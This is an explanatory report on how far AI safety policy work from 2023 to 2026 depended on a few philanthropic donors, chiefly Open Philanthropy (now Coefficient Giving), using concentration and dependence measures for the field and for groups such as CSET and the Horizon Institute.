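# How far AI safety policy work depended on a few philanthropic donors, and what that says about its public support

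## Who funded AI safety policy work in 2023

AI safety policy work aims to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence through laws, standards and government decisions, while technical safety research tries to make the systems themselves more reliable. The most serious of these risks are existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In 2023, when governments first took up these risks, a handful of philanthropic donors paid for many of the think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups that worked on them. The best known was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that spent mainly one couple's fortune and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

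In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In September Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from technology executives and researchers. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Political interest in severe risks then fell. A licensing scheme that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that autumn did not become law, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office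 in January 2025.

### The donors and their fortunes

Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and founded the software company Asana in 2008, and Tuna is a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put Moskovitz's fortune at $10 billion and the couple's contributions to their foundation, Good Ventures, at another $10 billion. They were early signers of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

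The couple's giving draws on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and work do the most good. The movement took ideas from the philosopher Peter Singer, among others, and won followers at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. Many of its members would pay for malaria prevention before giving to a local American food bank, an example from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Some also argue for spending money now to spare people in the future from suffering, which leads them to focus on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Many early AI safety donors came to the subject this way.

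Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. He invested his Skype money in European start-ups and was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) cited an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019 and reported that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency prices then soared and crashed, so the figure is a poor guide to his wealth in 2023. Tallinn also co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

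Most of the Future of Life Institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch, values his 2021 gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, though selling such a gift can bring in a quite different amount. The institute keeps part of the money as an endowment. In *Finances*, it calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says that he has no role in its decisions.

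A fourth source, the FTX Future Fund, had gone by 2023. It opened in February 2022, funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI. In its launch announcement, the Future Fund (2022) said that it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Its first open call drew about 1,700 applications. FTX went bankrupt that November.

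### How a grant moves

Open Philanthropy usually recommended grants, which other bodies then paid. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna, notes that Good Ventures has no staff, so it relied on Open Philanthropy's employees to find and investigate recipients. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from 2025, lists the bodies that paid the grants, most commonly the Good Ventures foundation, but also donor-advised funds, a public charity and a 501(c)(4) organisation, named after a section of the US tax code. The word "recommend" overstates the distance between Open Philanthropy and its funders, since Tuna chaired the board of the company that employed the grant investigators and Moskovitz also sat on it.

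The choice of vehicle matters because US tax law sets different rules for each on lobbying and on disclosure.

| Vehicle | What it is | Lobbying | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation (Good Ventures) | A charity that usually lives on one family's or company's money | Pays a penalty tax if it lobbies or earmarks a grant for lobbying | Its main donors and each grant |
| Public charity, or 501(c)(3) | A charity with many donors or a public function | Allowed within limits | Its grants, but not its donors' names |
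| Donor-advised fund | An account at a public charity; the donor advises on grants, but the charity owns the money | Same limits as the charity | The charity's grants, but not which donor advised them |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | A nonprofit whose donors get no charitable tax deduction | Allowed without limit in pursuit of its purpose | Its grants, but not its donors' names |

A reader of tax filings can therefore trace a Good Ventures grant from the couple to the recipient, but cannot do so when the money passes through a donor-advised fund. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, observe that much information is available on what flows into such funds and relatively little on what they end up supporting. Open Philanthropy voluntarily filled part of this gap by publishing the size of many grants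 and its reasons for them.

Tallinn's giving shows how much depends on such voluntary disclosure. Much of it goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund" and is not a foundation. It collects applications, and a changing group of independent assessors judges them, guided by the donors' priorities. The money mostly leaves through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so a tax filing would list that foundation as the giver. Tallinn's name appears beside each grant only because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its own list. The recipient can also be hard to identify, since small groups often have no charitable status and use another charity's. In the 2025 round, for instance, a grant for the AI Policy Institute went to a charity called the Hack Foundation. Donors have also begun to fund grants jointly, and many in the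 fund's 2026 round came from both Tallinn and Moskovitz.

The new name changed little about this structure. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the same four kinds of paying body, and Tuna still chairs the board. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it took the new name because it wanted to serve many donors. It had moved more than $100 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024 and over twice that in 2025. Most of that outside money went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

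### What the money paid for

Three kinds of organisation received most of the policy money that later drew attention. One is the think tank, which studies policy and briefs officials. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and he planned to start with the security implications of AI. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it thought national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and that Matheny was unusually alert to those dangers. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and so bring on premature regulation, and that the case for the grant rested heavily on Matheny. He went on to the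 Biden White House, and by 2023 he was running RAND, a much older think tank that also took Open Philanthropy's money.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of fellows who work as technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It grew out of a programme that Open Philanthropy funded in 2022. Politico reported in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation. Blumenthal, the co-author of the licensing proposal, also had a Horizon fellow. The arrangement is legal and fairly common. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which are not AI safety groups, also fund fellows in Congress.

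The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute also funds other charities, and by its own accounts, these grants made up more than half of its spending in 2025. Tallinn has sat on its board since its founding and votes as one of five directors. Another advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety, whose statement made the news in May 2023, had received an Open Philanthropy grant some months before.

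### Why the donors came before the public

Open Philanthropy began to fund work on AI risk in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its 2020 paper *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explained its thinking on policy and used a piece of nuclear history as a model. As the Soviet Union broke apart in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the task force to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation that year. The programme it created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy said it did not think AI resembled loose nuclear weapons, but used the example to show that a foundation can sometimes affect a law a great deal by paying for the right experts at the right moment. The public plays no part in this account, in which two foundations,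 some scholars and a few senators were enough to bring about the programme.

Open Philanthropy was worried about "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. It acknowledged that few people in AI governance shared this focus, which it found understandable because the issues were speculative and beyond most institutions' planning horizon. It was also unsure what to ask governments to do. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might put countries with lower safety standards in the lead.

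It called this problem "sign uncertainty", because nobody could say whether reaching a goal would have a positive or negative effect. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If the chance of no effect is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. A donor who accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes, as Open Philanthropy did, can accept grants that have no effect far more easily than grants that may backfire.

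So it favored research, training and advice, and funded advocacy only for goals it had come to trust. By late 2020 it had listed 37 grants made at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them from that year. Most went to universities, think tanks and research groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that received its grant in 2016, is the only listed recipient with a large dues-paying membership.

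Open Philanthropy's method of choosing causes also helps explain why the money came early and from few donors. It applied three tests: how many people a problem affects and how badly, whether money can make progress on it, and how little other donors already spend on it. A grantmaker that applies the last test will often be the main funder of the causes it picks, at least at first. Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments must justify themselves to voters, whereas philanthropists are free to back "work that doesn't appeal to a wide audience". She was speaking later, and about philanthropy in general, but her description fits AI safety in 2015 well enough.

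Coefficient Giving conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and it asked other donors to contribute. It argued partly that a policy group's funders affect the group's standing, so a conservative group does better with recognisably conservative donors.

Concentration is the share of a field's funding that comes from its largest donors. A high share does not establish whether particular organisations depended on one donor for their income, whether the donor changed what they studied, what they said or whom they hired, or whether the donor stood to gain from the policies they favoured. Critics have inferred from the short list of donors that AI safety policy had no real constituency, meaning people outside the funded organisations who supported it and would act on that support.

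## Concentration: what share of the money came from the largest donors

Two numbers describe how concentrated a field's funding is. The simpler is the largest donor's share of all the money. The other is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of every funder's share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 for a field with one funder and 0.01 for a field with a hundred equal funders. Unlike the largest donor's share, it also reflects how the rest of the money is divided. If two funders each give half, the index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one gives half and fifty others give 1% each, the largest share is still 50%, but the index drops to about 0.26. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same index, which is two in the first example and about four in the second. American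 antitrust authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index passes 0.18, but that threshold is only a rough guide here because grantmaking is not a market.

### Three funds in 2023

Three funds gave most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2023, according to estimates drawn from the funders' own lists of grants. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism project that makes small grants to individuals and new groups, gave about $4.3 million. Of the three funds' combined $80.3 million, Open Philanthropy gave 57%, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 37% and the Long-Term Future Fund 5%, so the two largest together gave 95%. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.573² + 0.374² + 0.054² = 0.47,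 so funding among the three was about as concentrated as if it had come from two equal funders.

The Long-Term Future Fund also passed on money from other donors. In 2023 it received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and granted $6.7 million for all purposes. If Open Philanthropy's money was spread evenly across the fund's grants, it supplied about $2 million of the AI grants. If the $46 million does not already include this sum, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 60% and the index to 0.50.

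A single year can mislead, because funders usually record a grant in full when they award it. A five-year, $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre, for instance, counts entirely toward Open Philanthropy's figure for 2021 and adds nothing to 2023. Tallinn's fund has given $53 million to AI safety since 2019, more than half of it in 2023. Open Philanthropy stands out much more over the longer period. It had given about $336 million to AI safety, compared with Tallinn's $53 million, about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund and about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. That makes its share 78% and the index 0.63. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly survey of the field, give a similar total for Open Philanthropy, $330 million by 2023, and call it the field's main grantmaker.

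The collapse of FTX removed what might have become the largest funder. The Future Fund awarded $32 million between February and August 2022, though some of it may never have reached the recipients. Had the fund kept up that pace through 2023, it would have given about $64 million, more than Open Philanthropy, whose share would have been 32%. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that his organisation had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. The collapse more than halved its estimate of future money for catastrophic risks. Some of the concentration in 2023 therefore resulted from the collapse of FTX, not from higher spending by Open Philanthropy. Berger says that its grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much that year and that it had mostly hired staff instead. AI safety received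 about 6% of the more than $750 million that Open Philanthropy gave to all causes.

### Where the field ends

The 57% figure leaves out spending by AI companies, academic research funders and individual donors. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, spent an estimated $32 million on safety researchers in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the likely number of researchers by about twice their salaries. The companies' shared AI safety fund and an OpenAI grant programme, both announced late that year, add $10 million each. Academic research adds about $11 million, nearly all of it from a National Science Foundation programme, and individual donors add about $2 million.

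Including these raises the field's total funding to about $145 million and lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 32%. That share would be 28% if company spending were at the top of its range and 35% if it were at the bottom. The index falls to about 0.2.

Including British government money changes the shares again. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million, about $125 million, for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Counting the whole sum makes the government the largest funder, with 46%, and leaves Open Philanthropy with 17%.

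| What counts as the field in 2023 | Total | Open Philanthropy's share | Largest funder's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grantmaking funds | $80m | 57% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Also companies, universities, industry funds and individuals | $145m | 32% | 32% | about 0.2 |
| Also the British taskforce's full £100m | $270m | 17% | 46% (British government) | about 0.27 |

The last row shows why two measures are useful. Open Philanthropy's share falls by nearly half, but the index rises because the government replaces it as the dominant funder. The row overstates the government's share because the £100 million was an initial commitment, not a year's spending. If the taskforce spent a quarter of it in 2023, Open Philanthropy's share would be 26%.

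Money from the companies and the government belongs in a measure of how much AI safety work there was, but most of it should be left out when measuring who paid for the think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups. The $32 million went to the companies' own researchers, and no think tank could apply for it. The industry funds were for technical research, and the taskforce was a part of the government that the policy groups hoped to advise. The narrow count is therefore more relevant to the dispute about AI policy, although it too covers all of AI safety, much of which is technical research.

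Open Philanthropy's share also depends on whether AI ethics grants count as AI safety money. Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a movement concerned with bias, transparency, labour and power, and the AI safety community as one concerned with severe and catastrophic risks. They warn that this division oversimplifies, because people on both sides may worry about privacy, manipulation or independent auditing. They also say that AI ethics had unusual success in getting governments' attention. Its funders rarely appear in counts of AI safety money. In November 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation approved $200,000 for the AI Policy and Governance Working Group to develop policy frameworks for both "near- and long-term harms". This grant is clearly for AI policy, but only some definitions would make it AI safety policy. Including such grants adds donors and lowers Open Philanthropy's share.

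### Policy grants alone

No published figure shows how much of the 2023 money went to policy. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* uses one label, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", for both technical and policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the programme supported research to prevent accidents as well as work on strategy and policy.

Open Philanthropy's AI label is a poor measure of its policy spending, as twenty consecutive grant entries from March and April 2023 show. Seven of them carry the label, for a total of $11.5 million. Two grants make up more than nine tenths of that sum: $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation for fellowships and research on emerging technology, and $5 million to the National Science Foundation for its programme on safe machine-learning systems. Of these two, only the RAND grant is policy money. Open Philanthropy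 filed $7.8 million for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose interests include AI, under "Innovation Policy", and a workshop on AI research and governance under a heading for building up the workforce on catastrophic risks.

Grants for general support are harder still to sort. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* records $3 million for GovAI, a British institute that researches AI governance and trains people for the field, so this grant clearly counts as policy. The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify because it combines research, field-building and advocacy. It received $4 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, and another $1.9 million in October, which Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes as about a year of operating money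 before support ended. The RAND and GovAI grants total $8.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's policy spending in 2023 was certainly higher than that.

Anyone who wants a proper total has to sort the grants by hand. Open Philanthropy did this for the list of AI governance grants it published in 2020. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* later split the grants into "Policy" and "Non-Policy", mostly by their names, and warned that the result contained errors. It found $28 million of technical grants for 2024. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has since put its 2024 commitments for technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million. The two figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. Grants under other headings, grants not yet public and different definitions of "technical" could each explain part of the gap.

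Campos and Schiff write that funders such as Open Philanthropy rapidly increased their policy grants after ChatGPT. Berger said that catastrophic-risk grants had not grown much in 2023. Both could be true if money moved to policy from other work, but Berger's statement does not suggest that a large amount of new money went to policy that year.

The share for policy alone could be higher or lower than 57%. Open Philanthropy was the older and larger supporter of think tanks, and Berger saw little other philanthropic money for catastrophic AI risks, which points to a higher share. But Open Philanthropy had long been wary of paying for advocacy, which left room for other donors, and the Future of Life Institute's *2023 grants* lists grants that the three-fund sum leaves out. Estimating the policy share would take a grant-by-grant count, so 57% is only a placeholder for it.

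### 2025 and 2026

By 2025, AI safety had much more money and more funders. The figures below are estimates based on public grants, funders' announcements and some guesswork, and they again cover AI safety as a whole.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
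| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund | none | $20m |
| Smaller funds | under $20m | under $25m |
| **Total** | about $550m | about $1,800m |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | about 73% | about 56% |
| **Herfindahl index** | about 0.55 | about 0.37 |

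Concentration rose between 2023 and 2025 because Open Philanthropy's giving grew much faster than that of the next largest funder, Tallinn's fund. Tallinn's fund gave $30 million in 2023 and $35 million in 2025, but its share of the money fell from 37% to 6%. The 2025 list includes more funders than the 2023 list, which makes the increase in concentration look smaller. Counting only the three funds on the 2023 list, Open Philanthropy's share rose from 57% to more than 90%. Concentration is expected to fall in 2026 because of money from Longview and from the OpenAI Foundation, whose funding depends on its stake in OpenAI. On the 2026 figures, the field would be about as concentrated as one with three equal funders.

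Some of the expected figures for 2026 are more reliable than others. Coefficient Giving's figure comes from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which reported that the organization was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longview's $350 million is an estimate that doubles what it added to its running total in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on about $130 million in grants already announced and a plan to give away $1 billion for all purposes. If the OpenAI Foundation stopped at $130 million and Longview gave nothing more after June, Coefficient Giving's share would be about two thirds.

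Double counting has the opposite effect, because these funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons has money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, a crowdfunding platform. Most of these sums are too small to matter, but Longview's might not be, since much of its earlier funding seems to have come from Open Philanthropy. At the extreme, if all of Longview's $350 million for 2026 came from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient Giving's share would be 69% rather than 56%.

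Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, which is lower than the $400 million estimate. It covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and it is unclear from the post whether that includes policy grants. The $400 million estimate adds up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. With the lower figure, Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total is 70%, so the choice of figure makes little difference to the share.

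Large grants make annual shares fluctuate. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant equals about 9% of all the money expected that year. Coefficient Giving also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Counting money when it is spent rather than when it is promised would spread these grants over several years and lower the 2026 total.

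Coefficient Giving's share also differs from Moskovitz and Tuna's, because it directs other donors' money too. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If as much as $100 million of that outside money went to AI safety, Good Ventures would have supplied about $300 million, or 54% of the field's total for 2025. Control over the field's money is more concentrated than the sources of that money.

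### A small field and a large donor

Coefficient Giving admitted that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of the money, and argued for less concentration because a dominant funder's mistakes become the field's mistakes. As an example, it cited its own slowness to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding such research while Coefficient Giving caught up.

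Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimated at about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The small size of the AI safety field helps explain why its largest donors provided such a high share of the money. Open Philanthropy's $46 million made it the largest funder of AI safety in 2023, but the same sum would have been at most about 0.5% of climate philanthropy. A donor with several billion dollars will dominate almost any field that is small enough, even without intending to.

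The ratio implies a much smaller share for 2024, though, than the counts for 2023 and 2025 give. A twentieth of $9 billion to $15 billion is $450 million to $750 million. If philanthropists gave that much to AI safety and security in 2024, Coefficient Giving's $168 million would have been between 22% and 37% of it, which is still a concentrated share. Coefficient Giving may have used a wider definition of the field in the climate comparison, a narrower one for its own commitments, or both. From its published numbers, we can conclude only that it was the largest funder and that its share was roughly between a quarter and three quarters.

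### Weiss-Blatt's totals

The totals that AI safety's opponents cite most often come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. People have used them to argue that a few rich donors bought the debate, although they measure the size of the funding, not its concentration. Weiss-Blatt wrote in her Techdirt article *2023*, a review of that year's alarm about AI, that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Her sources were the organisations' websites and two public collections of grant data. She named Open Philanthropy as the main funder, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The total excludes work on nearer problems such as privacy, fairness and disinformation.

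This total is fairly plausible. The four funders' separate totals, given above, come to about $430 million, and a few large gifts from cryptocurrency holders would account for much of the rest. But the total covers ten years of giving to AI safety as a whole, so it gives little indication of how much went to policy. It also includes Future Fund grants, some of which recipients had to return after the bankruptcy. The 2023 sum was about $80 million.

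Her next total exceeded $1 billion because it included one large gift. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that her figure of $500 million and another summary's figure of $883 million had both left out the $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million is the paper value of Vitalik Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift. Her new total therefore combines $500 million that funders awarded to researchers and policy groups with $665 million that one institute received and still partly holds.

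Fortune (2025) repeated the larger figure in an article on David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and reported that Weiss-Blatt singled out Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, among the donors. But the larger figure reduces Open Philanthropy's share, because it counts Buterin's gift in full. That gift is 57% of the $1.165 billion, which makes Buterin the largest donor, while Open Philanthropy's $336 million is 29%. Without the gift, Open Philanthropy is the largest donor by a wide margin, but the total falls to about half a billion dollars.

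By October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion. Grants made by the end of 2025 come to only about $1.9 billion, counting her $1.165 billion, Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 and the $550 million that all funders gave in 2025. Most of the remaining billion could have come from commitments in 2026, but the year had two months left, so a total for it would be partly a projection, and some of the commitments were for work in 2027 and 2028. Counting transfers between allied organisations would also raise the total. If Coefficient Giving gives a dollar to the Long-Term Future Fund and that fund gives it to a researcher, counting both grants records two dollars, although the researcher receives only one.

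Another opponent, the conservative group Bull Moose Project, gave an even larger figure, claiming that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls that number deceptive. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2024, 2025 and 2026 come to about $1.5 billion. TNW, a technology news site, estimated that Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

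## Dependence: how much of each organisation's income came from one donor

A donor that dominates a field may still provide only a small share of one recipient's income. Good Ventures paid RAND $26.7 million in 2023, a large sum beside the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, though some of RAND's money was for biosecurity. The payments equalled about 6% of the $467 million that RAND took in during its 2023 financial year. The Horizon Institute received a single grant of $11.8 million from Good Ventures, which made up 99% of its income in its first year.

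Dependence is the money that one donor gives an organisation, g, divided by the organisation's total income, R:

D = g / R

Concentration is a donor's share of all the money in the field, whereas dependence is its share of one organisation's income. If every recipient got all its income from AI safety funding, their average dependence on Open Philanthropy, weighted by income, would equal its share of the field, which was 57% in 2023 on the narrowest count. A 57% average could mean that every group got 57% of its income from Open Philanthropy, or that some got all of it and others none. The equality does not hold when recipients include an organisation like RAND, which gets most of its income from outside the field.

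### Working out a share

American charities report their total income each year on a tax return called Form 990. The public copy omits donors' names, so working out one donor's share also requires the donors' own lists of grants. Commercial databases match the two, but their totals are easy to misread. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists $50.0 million in grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $39.3 million, or 79%. Good Ventures' share of RAND's total income was much smaller, because the database covers only grants from other nonprofits and omits the government contracts that provide most of RAND's income.

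Multi-year grants cause larger errors. Suppose a group receives a five-year grant of $10 million from one donor and raises $1 million a year elsewhere. If it counts the whole grant as income in the first year, its dependence on that donor is 10/11, or 91%, that year and zero in each of the next four. Over all five years it is 10/15, or 67%, which describes the group's position much better.

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* set out the accounting rule for when a charity counts a promised grant as income. It counts an unconditional promise when it receives the promise, even if the cash comes later, but a conditional promise only once it has substantially met the conditions. Two groups with grants of the same size can therefore report very different incomes in the same year if only one donor attached conditions. The remedy is to add up several years' income or to spread each grant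 over the period it was meant to cover.

Some organisations do not file their own returns. The finances of a university centre or a charity's project appear only as part of the parent institution's accounts.

### The two organisations that Open Philanthropy started

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET, a Georgetown think tank. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists two more grants, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, bringing the total to $101.92 million. Open Philanthropy described the last grant, which ran for three years, as an addition to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI.

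When CSET announced the new money in 2021, it said that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, taking total funding above $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Politico later repeated the $42 million. Adding that to the original $55 million gives only $97 million, so CSET's total must include something else, most likely the $8 million from January. Open Philanthropy's own figure for the increase is $38.92 million, and neither organisation has explained the $3.08 million difference. Open Philanthropy's figure is safer to use because it is exact and belongs to a particular award. The difference is about 3% of the total and hardly affects the estimate of CSET's dependence.

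CSET's list of donors supplies the rest of the calculation. CSET (2023) sorted everyone who had supported it since 2019 into bands by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy stood alone in the top band, above $100 million. The other twelve donors gave much less:

| Band | Donors | Least they could have given | Most they could have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m to $6m | 3 | $3.0m | $18.0m |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 2 | $1.0m | $2.0m |
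| $200,000 to $499,999 | 4 | $0.8m | $2.0m |
| Under $200,000 | 3 | $0.03m | $0.4m |
| **Total** | **12** | **$4.8m** | **$22.4m** |

Open Philanthropy supplied between 82% ($101.92 million of $124.3 million) and 95% ($101.92 million of $106.8 million) of CSET's money, depending on how much the twelve other donors gave. Politico's description of CSET as funded "almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy is close to the truth at either end of that range. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. None of the other donors, who included the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, could have given more than $6 million in five years, and even together they could not have kept on a staff of 63 for long.

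When an organisation depends this heavily on one donor, the donor's decision on renewal determines whether it can stay at its present size. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. By the August 2021 grant he had left and Dewey Murdick was running the centre, but Open Philanthropy renewed its support. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff whose jobs depended on that decision.

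The Horizon Institute began inside Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET, ran the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until he set up a separate charity. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had no experience running a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the fellows who started in 2022. Politico asked Zwetsloot in 2023 how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and he did not answer.

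Horizon's first tax return does not name the donor, but matching its figures to grants shows that all of Horizon's income in 2022, its first year, came from Open Philanthropy's funding bodies. One part of the return, Form 990, tests whether a charity has broad public support. The charity adds up whatever each large private donor gave beyond 2% of total support. According to the data in Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon's total support was $11,937,990, 2% of which is $238,760, and it reported an excess of $11,599,230. If the excess came from a single donor, that donor gave $11,837,990 (the excess plus the 2%), which is exactly the size of a grant that Good Ventures reported making to Horizon. The remaining $100,000 matches a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a sister body.

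The same grant shows how badly a single year can mislead. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* dates the $11.8 million to 2023, the year under which Good Ventures' payment appears, while Horizon counted it as income in 2022. Dividing it by Horizon's 2023 income of $4.35 million gives a share of 272%. Horizon's income over its first three years is a better base:

| Year | Income | Spending |
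|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9m | $0.2m |
| 2023 | $4.4m | $4.2m |
| 2024 | $13.1m | $5.2m |
| **Total** | **$29.4m** | **$9.7m** |

The two grants from Open Philanthropy's bodies make up 41% of Horizon's $29.4 million income over the three years. The true share is probably higher, because much of the later money came through donor-advised funds. The largest gift of 2024 was $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that runs such funds. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists the "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)" and, separately, the trust alone, so Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives through the trust, as do other donors. If the $7.5 million was Open Philanthropy's, its share of Horizon's income was 66%. Counting the almost $3 million it spent on the first fellows would add a few percentage points to either figure.

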